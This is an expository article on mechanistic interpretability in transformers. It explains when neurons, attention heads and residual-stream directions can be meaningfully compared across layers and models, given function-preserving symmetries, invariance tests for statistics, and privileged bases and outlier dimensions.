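# When Weights and Features Can Be Compared Across Layers and Across Models

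## What is compared: weights, activations and features in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a neural network produce its outputs. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of it consists of checking whether something found in one layer or model also exists in another, which can lead to claims such as "neuron 300 in layer 5 does the same job in both models."

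That sentence needs a test of sameness other than the number 300, which carries no information by itself. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) illustrates that swapping two hidden neurons together with their weights gives a different set of weights but exactly the same function. Two neurons might count as the same if they respond to the same inputs, or if they have the same effect on everything the model computes afterwards. A pair of neurons could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

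Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs across five training runs of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The runs shared an architecture and training data but started from different random weights. The researchers ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the others. With many thousands of candidates, the best match will correlate well partly by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation found with a randomly rotated copy of the other model's neurons. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) beat this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. In the small one, about 4 percent did. The 0.5 cutoff is a convention, as the paper acknowledges, but most neurons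 fail this test of sameness even though models that differ only in their starting weights should be about the easiest to match.

The models may still hold the same information, spread over combinations of neurons. Making sense of that takes a little linear algebra.

### Vectors, bases and dot products

A vector is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The numbers depend on the choice of axes, called a basis. For example, the arrow (3, 4) has length 5, so if we turn the axes until the first one points along the arrow, its coordinates become (5, 0). Someone who compared the first coordinates, 3 and 5, without accounting for the change of basis might wrongly conclude that the arrows differ.

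The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when the angle is greater. Rotating both vectors together generally changes their coordinates but not their dot product, so the dot product is safer to compare than individual coordinates.

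A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix, so each coordinate of the output is the dot product of the input with one row of the matrix. Applying two linear maps in a row is the same as applying one whose matrix is the product of their matrices. A network that contained only linear maps would therefore be equivalent to a single matrix, and the nonlinear steps between the maps prevent this.

### One transformer block

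A language model splits its text into tokens and looks up a vector, the embedding, for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every block of the transformer then makes two additions to the stream $x$, one from an attention layer and one from a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x')).$$

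At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from it by applying a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The width of the stream, $d$, ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

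Norm stands for normalization, which keeps the numbers at a manageable size. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, modern models normalize before each layer, and two versions are common:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{s}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}\odot\gamma.$$

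Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$, and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The model learns the gains $\gamma$ and biases $\beta$, one of each per coordinate. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the mean. With all gains at 1 and no bias, LayerNorm sends both (1, 3) and (11, 13) to (−1, 1), because they differ only by a constant added to every coordinate. RMSNorm sends them to about (0.45, 1.34) and (0.91, 1.08). Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* and found comparable performance with 7 to 64 percent less running time on tasks such as translation. Models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm.

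The gains matter for comparison because they stretch the vector along the model's own axes. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid centered at the origin, with a shape determined only by the gains. Researchers often multiply the gains into the matrix that follows, so that they are no longer separate parameters. RMSNorm's division can't be absorbed this way because the divisor changes from input to input.

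An attention layer moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with four matrices. From the normalized stream $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$, all in a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, scores how much position $j$ matters to position $i$. Softmax turns the scores for the current and earlier positions into weights $a_{ij}$. The head then averages the values with these weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to full width:

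$$\mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that in this basic design the matrices matter only in pairs. The attention scores depend on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and the content moved between positions depends on $W_O W_V$. A single coordinate of a query is used only in the dot product with a key.

The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

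The function $g$ is nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of $g$'s output is a neuron, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Row 300 of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines which inputs activate neuron 300. Column 300 of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. The two tests of sameness from the opening example correspond roughly to this row and this column. Ferrando and colleagues usefully reserve "neuron" for the outputs of such a function and call other coordinates "dimensions," including those of the residual stream.

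*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the common changes that actual models make to this design. Llama 3 has heads that share keys and values, and a gated MLP in which each neuron multiplies the results of two input vectors. DeepSeek-V3 divides the MLP into many "experts," only a few of which run for a given token. With all these changes, layers still read from a stream and add to it.

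### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions of activation space, each of which can combine many coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the familiar example from word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen," as if gender and royalty each had a direction. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents in this or a similar way. In the linear picture, an activation $h$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, and the dot product of $h$ with one of them estimates how strongly that feature is present. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature changes the model's behavior. They treat the linear picture as an approximation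 that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found features that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates it in very small networks trained to compress a list of made-up features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when the features were active most of the time. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored extra ones in directions that were not all perpendicular. This causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as several others, but the interference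 is small if few features are active at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

If features do overlap like this, some method has to separate them, and the usual one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network that takes in an activation $h$, computes a long list of nonnegative strengths $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b)$, and rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z$, plus in most versions a constant vector. In the standard form, training minimizes

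$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the second term, the sum of the strengths times a constant $\lambda$, pushes most of them to zero. What comes out is a fixed dictionary of directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), several times longer than $d$, together with a short list of active entries for each activation. Some SAEs simply keep the $k$ largest strengths, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate an entry most and describes what they have in common. An entry is only a candidate for a feature. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 percent of the entries may almost never activate. The order of the entries is also arbitrary, so "entry 300" means as little as "neuron 300." A crosscoder, which has one shared set of features for several layers or models, is one attempt to get around this.

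### Three objects and four settings

Weights stay fixed once training ends, so a researcher can compare them without running either model. Activations exist only for particular inputs, so comparing them requires running the same texts through both models, or through one model when comparing its layers. This produces two tables, each with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. The rows correspond because they represent the same tokens, but the columns may not, and the result depends on the choice of texts. Features also depend on the method used to find them, so differently trained SAEs can produce different dictionaries even when the underlying models agree.

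What the two sides already share also matters. Two layers of one model share a residual stream, so a vector that an early layer wrote may still be there, unchanged, twenty layers later. People who compare layers mostly want to find out where a feature first appears and which later parts of the model use it.

Checkpoints of a single training run share an origin, and so do a model and its fine-tune (a version trained further, usually on narrower data). Neuron 300 after fine-tuning is the same neuron 300 with somewhat different weights, so it makes sense to subtract the old weights from the new to see what the training changed. The course notes of Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), *Formulation*, describe an experiment by Guy Dar, Mor Geva and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge the sentiment of movie reviews. They multiplied the weight changes by the embedding matrix to get scores over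 the vocabulary, and found words that people use to praise or criticize a film. Comparing checkpoints also shows when something forms and whether it lasts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five GPT-2 runs at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, and found that the neurons the runs had in common mostly persisted from one checkpoint to the next, especially in deeper layers.

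Independent training runs of one architecture produce matrices of the same shape, often from the same data, but they start from different weights. Researchers compare these runs to learn whether a finding in one model holds in others. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that if the same mechanisms recur, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model. If the low-level details differ every time, they argue, months of manual work on one model are hard to justify, and the effort should go into automated methods. Whether two models look alike can depend on the frame in which their weights are expressed. In another experiment described in the notes by Loftus and colleagues, Dar, Geva and colleagues tried to match the layers of two separately trained copies of BERT, an older language model from Google. The pairing looked random when they used the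 raw weights, but layers with similar functions matched once they expressed both sets of weights as scores over the vocabulary.

Models with different architectures usually don't even have the same number of coordinates, so nobody can match the coordinates one to one. Researchers who compare such models tend to have a practical aim, such as reusing probes and steering vectors, which take work to find. A probe is a direction whose dot product with an activation detects a concept, and a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to an activation to push the output toward a concept. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) transfers steering vectors from a small model to a larger one of the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transfers probes from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter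 one. It also takes vectors that change the language of the answer and transfers them from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that concept vectors in language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between the activations of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using neutral text unrelated to the concepts they studied. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, but nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds the study had set in advance.

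## Which changes of coordinates leave a model's behavior unchanged

A function-preserving symmetry is a reversible rule for changing a network's weights that keeps its output the same on every possible input. If $f(\theta, x)$ is the output for weights $\theta$ and input $x$, and $g\cdot\theta$ stands for the changed weights, the condition is

$$f(g\cdot\theta,\, x) = f(\theta,\, x)\quad\text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x.$$

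Zhao and colleagues also list weaker kinds of symmetry, such as changes that preserve only the average loss or only the outputs on one batch of data. These are less useful for comparing models, because two networks can produce the same outputs on one batch and different outputs everywhere else.

### A two-neuron example

Take a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. Network A has hidden weights (1, 0) and (0, 2) and output weights (3, 1). Network B has hidden weights (0, 1) and (3, 0) and output weights (2, 1). Written out, they compute

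$$A(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2), \qquad B(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1).$$

The networks $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1)$ both equal $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. Yet their hidden weight matrices, flattened into vectors, are (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3, 0). The cosine between these vectors is zero, as we would expect from unrelated matrices. The hidden activations also differ. On the input (1, 1) they are (1, 2) and (1, 3), although both networks output 5.

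Two changes turn A into B. One swaps the neurons, and the other multiplies a neuron's hidden weights by a positive number and divides its output weight by the same number. Some quantities stay the same under both changes. For example, multiplying each neuron's hidden weights by its output weight gives (3, 0) and (0, 2) in both networks, only in a different order.

Two networks can compute the same function even when no swap or rescaling turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues mention the single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)$, which outputs zero everywhere both for $a=0, b=0$ and for $a=0, b=-1$, though no rescaling turns a bias of 0 into −1. So failing to find a symmetry between two models doesn't prove that they behave differently.

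### Neurons and attention heads

Reordering works in the MLP of any transformer. If the matrix $P$ permutes the neurons, the replacement

$$W_{\text{in}} \to P W_{\text{in}}, \qquad b_{\text{in}} \to P b_{\text{in}}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}} P^\top$$

changes only their numbering. Rescaling depends on the nonlinear function. ReLU allows it, but the smooth functions in most language models, such as GELU in GPT-2, do not. Gated MLPs get a version of it back, because one of their two branches is linear. A Llama-style block computes

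$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the rule: multiply row $j$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ by $c_j$, divide column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c_j$, and leave the gate alone. Here $c_j$ can even be negative, so the sign of such a neuron's activation is as arbitrary as its number.

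Rotating the neurons doesn't preserve the model's behavior. Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *Gauge Quant* that when a rotation mixes the coordinates, a function that acts on each coordinate separately gives a different result if applied before the rotation than after it. For example, ReLU sends (1, −1) to (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation then gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

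Attention heads have much more freedom, because no nonlinearity stands between the matrices of a pair. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is, up to a constant factor, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$. For any invertible matrix $A$ we can replace

$$W_Q \to A W_Q, \qquad W_K \to A^{-\top} W_K,$$

and the two changes cancel in the product. In the same way, any invertible $B$ gives $W_V \to B W_V$ and $W_O \to W_O B^{-1}$. The heads of a layer add their outputs, so their order is arbitrary too. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a proof that a single attention layer of this basic kind has no other symmetries, as long as its matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Almost all weights meet these conditions. For a deep network with many layers, nobody has a complete list.

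Most current models shrink the query-key freedom by using rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the distance between the tokens through a rotation matrix $R_{j-i}$ in the middle:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j.$$

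With RoPE, $A$ and its inverse cancel only if $A$ commutes with the rotation $R_{j-i}$. Most matrices don't. For example, stretching a plane along one axis and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Tran and colleagues prove that, besides reordering heads, the only query-key changes still allowed are rotating and scaling each pair of dimensions. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from $128^2 = 16{,}384$ to 128. The value and output matrices still allow any invertible change of coordinates, because RoPE isn't applied to them.

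Heads that share keys also have less freedom to change coordinates, because they must all use the same change. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates the effect for Llama 2 70B, which has 64 query heads but only 8 sets of keys. Sharing keys reduces the number of free parameters in a layer's query-key coordinate changes from 1,048,576 to 131,072, and RoPE reduces it further to 1,024.

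### The residual stream

Suppose for the moment that all gains of an RMSNorm model equal 1. RMSNorm then only divides a vector by a multiple of its length, and an orthogonal map $Q$ doesn't change lengths, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

This lets us rotate the whole stream. We apply $Q$ to the embeddings and to everything that a layer writes, and undo it wherever a layer reads:

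$$W_{\text{write}} \to Q W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}} Q^\top.$$

The unembedding counts as a read, and any bias a layer adds to the stream is also multiplied by $Q$. A layer that received $W_{\text{read}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$ now receives $W_{\text{read}} Q^\top Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, which is the same vector. Its heads and neurons therefore compute what they did before, and only the result they add back to the stream is rotated. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* by following the stream from the embedding to the output.

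SliceGPT rotates the residual stream so that its axes line up with the directions of greatest variation, then deletes the axes that vary least. This removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99 percent of its performance on tasks without examples in the prompt. QuaRot (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a rotation for the opposite purpose, to spread a few very large coordinates over all the others so that 4 bits per number are enough. It can merge a rotation of the values into the weights in advance, but because of RoPE it has to rotate the queries and keys while the model is running.

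We can also rescale the residual stream with almost no effect on the model's behavior. If we multiply the embeddings and everything the layers write by the same positive number, the normalization before each read divides that number out, except for a tiny error from the constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero.

LayerNorm is stricter because its mean subtraction removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, ..., 1). A rotation that moves this direction causes LayerNorm to remove the wrong part. In the earlier example, LayerNorm sent (1, 3) to (−1, 1). If we flip the sign of the first input coordinate, LayerNorm sends (−1, 3) to (−1, 1) as well, but if the flip were a symmetry, the output would be (1, 1). The only orthogonal maps that are symmetries are those that preserve the all-ones direction, apart from an overall change of sign. *Transformer models are gauge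 invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) identifies these with the rotations of a space with one fewer dimension.

This restriction comes from the way the model is written. SliceGPT avoids it by moving the mean subtraction into the embedding and the write matrices, so that the stream has mean zero before any normalization. LayerNorm then does the same thing as RMSNorm, so we can replace it with RMSNorm and use any rotation.

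### Why RMSNorm models have two symmetry groups

Some papers on RMSNorm models report that the residual stream allows all orthogonal maps, while others report that it allows only signed permutations. Both are right, because they describe different operations. Normalization without the gain allows all orthogonal maps, but applying the gains of real models, which differ from 1, generally restricts these to signed permutations.

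The first result requires absorbing the gains into the read matrices, where they act as a diagonal matrix. We can then rotate:

$$W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,Q^\top, \qquad \gamma \to (1, \dots, 1).$$

SliceGPT and QuaRot both do this, and it makes every orthogonal map available.

The second result keeps the gains as separate parameters. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, asks which orthogonal maps then still work. The rotated model needs a new list of gains that does the job of the old one, which means that $Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,Q^\top$ has to be diagonal. With gains (2, 1), swapping the axes works and gives (1, 2). Flipping a sign works too and changes nothing. But a 45-degree turn gives

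$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and no list of gains can reproduce the off-diagonal entries. Sweeney's theorem is that only signed permutations remain, provided that every two coordinates have different gains in at least one of the model's RMSNorm layers. If two coordinates had equal gains everywhere, we could still rotate them into each other. Sweeney checked five public models, including two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and found ties within single layers but no pair that was tied in all of them.

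For LayerNorm models with explicit gains, the theorem allows only permutations and one sign flip of the entire stream. Randomly flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its output scores by as much as 105.8. Valid relabelings of seven other models changed their scores by about 0.0001 or less, which is rounding error. RMSNorm models also allow individual sign flips in the stream, which methods that align two models by permutation alone, such as Git Re-Basin, miss.

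Which group matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to copy a list of important coordinates from one RMSNorm model to another has to keep single coordinates intact, and signed permutations are the changes that do so. But if the claim is about the function a model computes, the larger group applies, even though the released file contains explicit gains. A model with all its gains at 1 is still an ordinary RMSNorm model, so the rotated version is simply another set of weights for the same architecture. (There is a small exception for models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, since absorbing the last gains makes the two differ.)

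### One choice for the network, or one for each layer

A rotation of the residual stream must be the same in every layer, because every layer reads from and adds to the same stream. A change of coordinates inside an attention head or an MLP affects only the weights of that head or MLP, so we can choose it separately in each layer.

| Part of the model | Changes that preserve the function | How often we can choose |
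|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Reordering; positive rescaling with ReLU; rescaling of the linear branch in gated MLPs | Once per layer |
| Order of attention heads | Reordering, together with all their matrices | Once per layer |
| Query-key pair | Any invertible map; with RoPE, turning and scaling each coordinate pair | Once per head, or per group that shares keys |
| Value-output pair | Any invertible map | Once per head, or per group that shares values |
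| Residual stream | Any orthogonal map with RMSNorm and absorbed gains; with LayerNorm, only those that preserve the all-ones direction, up to an overall sign | Once for the whole network |
| Unembedding | Adding the same vector to every token's row | Once for the whole network |

The change in the last row adds the same amount to every token's score. This doesn't affect the output of softmax, so the change preserves the model's probabilities but not its raw scores.

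van Nierop counts the continuous freedoms in the heads and the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the heads account for 1,179,648 free numbers. The rotation of the stream adds 293,761, for a total of about 1.3 percent of the model's parameters. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA the count is 201 million, but this leaves out the effect of RoPE. If we include it, the total drops to about 118 million.

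Skip connections carry the stream past each layer unchanged, so all layers must share the same rotation. Van Nierop shows that each layer could have its own rotation if every skip connection had its own matrix. Without such matrices, the dot product between a direction that layer 3 writes and a direction that layer 20 reads is the same in every rotated version of the model. Query coordinates in those two layers, however, can be changed independently. If two models differ only by a rotation of the stream, a single rotation must fit at every depth, so fitting a new one for each layer allows more freedom than the symmetry does.

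### The invariance argument

These symmetries lead to a test for any number that researchers compute from a model's internals. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, compute the same function.
2. A statistic $T$ describes that function, and not the particular weights or coordinates that implement it.
3. A description of one function can't have two different values.
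4. Therefore $T(\theta) = T(\theta')$.

The first premise follows from algebra, and the third is hard to deny. So if a statistic differs between $\theta$ and $\theta'$, we have to reject the second premise. The statistic may still measure something, but it depends on more than the function.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove a version of this and stress that the result depends on where in the model we take the activations. Cosines between vectors in the residual stream stay the same, at least in RMSNorm models, because rotations preserve angles. Cosines between keys can change. Suppose a head without RoPE has the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. If we multiply the second coordinate of all keys by 10 and divide that of all queries by 10, every attention score stays the same, but the cosine between the two keys falls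 to 0.10. The same problem occurs with RoPE, since each coordinate pair can still have its own scale. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It can discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function. This isn't evidence that KeyDiff performs badly, but it does undermine an explanation of its performance in terms of the angles between keys.

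Passing the test is not much of an achievement in itself. A statistic that equals 7 for every model passes.

### A component count that depends on the axes

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, shows how parallel analysis, a respected statistical method, can fail. The method estimates how many directions in a dataset carry real structure. It takes a table of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and computes the covariance spectrum, which is the variance along each principal component. It then shuffles each column separately, which destroys the correlations between columns, and computes the spectrum again. After many shuffles, it keeps the leading components that vary more than their shuffled counterparts usually do.

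Rotating the coordinates changes the spectrum of the shuffled data but not that of the original data. For example, if many points in a plane lie along the first axis, all the variance is in one column, and shuffling that column leaves its variance unchanged. The original component is no larger than the shuffled one, so the method counts zero components. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each column has half the variance, and shuffling turns the line into a cloud with about half the variance in every direction. The original component is now clearly larger than the shuffled one, so the method counts one component.

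Karasan tested whether this happens in five small language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using passages from three question-answering datasets. Karasan applied five random function-preserving changes of coordinates to each model, and its most likely output tokens on the test prompts stayed the same. The cleanest comparison used the four RMSNorm models and only centered the columns before the analysis, which guarantees that the original spectrum stays the same. The number of selected components changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. Each pair of runs used the same random seed, so differences in shuffling don't explain the result.

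The rest of the study used a longer procedure that also gave all columns equal variance. Changing coordinates there mostly had a modest effect on the number of components, with a median change of 2 when the original count was typically around 39. But the procedure then used these components to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and in the median comparison 26 percent of those judgments changed. Rerunning the four RMSNorm models with a new seed and the original coordinates changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the judgments. Two alternative scores, which Karasan built from dot products between activations, changed by less than one part in ten million when the coordinates changed. They were about as good at telling the passages apart, so using invariant scores sacrificed little accuracy in this case.

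More shuffles wouldn't fix the problem. Karasan proves that no method working only from the activation table can simultaneously preserve the distribution of values in every column, follow all rotations of the data, and remove the correlations. The experiment covers small models and a single method, so we can't infer from it how many published statistics have the same flaw. But it does show that the flaw can change practical decisions, and that it's easy to check for by rotating the model and computing the statistic again.

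### Training picks one set of weights

One can object that a trained model is more than its input-output function. Training returns one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people use. On this view, it shouldn't matter that a rotated copy, which nobody trained, would look different.

Weights that compute the same function are not interchangeable for every purpose. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that scaling an attention head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor changes the gradients of the two matrices in opposite directions. This can change a ranking of heads by gradient size even though the function is the same, and further training can produce different models from the two versions. Rounding also breaks the equivalence. Bento and Seabra fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B while learning rotations that suit low precision. At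 full precision, the model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 9.56 with or without the rotations. With weights rounded to 4 bits, its perplexity was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without them.

Training also partly narrows down the possible weights, because weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favors some equivalent networks over others. In the two-neuron example, that sum is 15 for both A and B, but rescaling each neuron so that its hidden and output weights have equal size reduces it to 10. Weight decay therefore pushes each neuron toward a particular scale. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the penalty, and, as Bento and Seabra point out, neither does rotation. Other parts of training may still favor certain axes, which experiments can test.

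So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that only the function is worth studying. But it disputes only the second premise, so a statistic that fails the test still can't be used to describe the function. Yao and colleagues make the same distinction. They hold that a property that changes under a symmetry belongs to the weights together with the procedure that produced them, and that anyone who wants to generalize it has to show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs. For example, measuring one checkpoint is enough to show that its coordinate 17 has unusually large activations, but showing that models trained this way develop a few such coordinates requires measuring several models.

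## Whether single coordinates carry meaning: privileged bases

Researchers often ask whether a layer has a "privileged basis," because a yes would seem to justify studying its coordinates one at a time. But people use the term for three different claims:

- The architecture treats the axes specially. MLP neurons are the standard case, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.
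- The activations are statistically unusual along the axes. For example, a few coordinates may be far larger than all the others.
- The same axes recur in independently trained models, so that a coordinate in one model has a counterpart in another that responds to the same inputs.

### How the three claims come apart

Most neurons in GPT-2 are privileged only by the architecture. Gurnee and colleagues found that the input to a neuron without a counterpart in other training runs usually follows a bell curve over many tokens. We would expect a similar distribution along a random direction.

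A few coordinates of the residual stream can become much larger than the rest during training, even when nothing in the architecture singles out an axis. This happens in models that use RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates. These large coordinates need not correspond across models. For example, the largest might respond to punctuation in one model and to the start of a text in another.

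An axis could also recur across models even if the architecture doesn't favor it and its statistics are ordinary. For example, coordinate 40 of one model's residual stream and coordinate 512 of another's might both track how positive a text is, with values no larger or more spread out than those of other coordinates.

An axis can be privileged in any of these senses without having a single meaning. A polysemantic neuron may respond to both French text and legal text, and the architecture still treats it specially. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out that such a unit can still carry more information about one property than a random mixture of all the units.

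### Outlier dimensions and kurtosis

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tries to explain Tim Dettmers's observation that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach up to 20 times the size of any other. This is surprising because layers read from and write to the stream through full matrices, which can use any direction equally well. A feature vector of length 100 pointing in a random direction in a 1,280-dimensional stream would typically change each coordinate by only about 3.

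They reproduced the effect in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions. They defined an outlier as a value above 6 or below −6 and ran about 131,000 tokens through the model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions had outliers.

Since the cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, they also used a measure without one, the kurtosis. For an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates and mean $\mu$, it is

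$$\mathrm{kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

The fourth power makes it very sensitive to a few large values. If 1,280 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis is about 3. Changing one of them to 20 raises it to about 74. (Many papers subtract 3 and report the "excess kurtosis.")

Arbitrary axes should give a kurtosis of 3, for the following reason:

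1. If the axes are arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction relative to them.
2. We can draw a random direction by sampling every coordinate independently from the same bell curve and then rescaling the vector, because a cloud of such points looks the same from every angle.
3. An activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and a sum of independent bell-curve variables again follows a bell curve.
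4. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

The kurtosis was far above 3 in the 200-million-parameter model, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations. A kurtosis above 3 is evidence that the axes are special, but they could still be special at a kurtosis of 3 if the features themselves have bell-shaped activations.

### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

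Elhage and colleagues tested LayerNorm as a likely cause of the heavy tails, because its mean subtraction and separate gains depend on the axes. They replaced it with a version that has neither. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. He, Noci and colleagues (2024) later compared several kinds of normalization in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* and found the highest kurtosis in the model whose normalization had no trainable gains.

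Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the stream of the trained model without LayerNorm and adjusted the weights to match. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by much less than it varies between random seeds.

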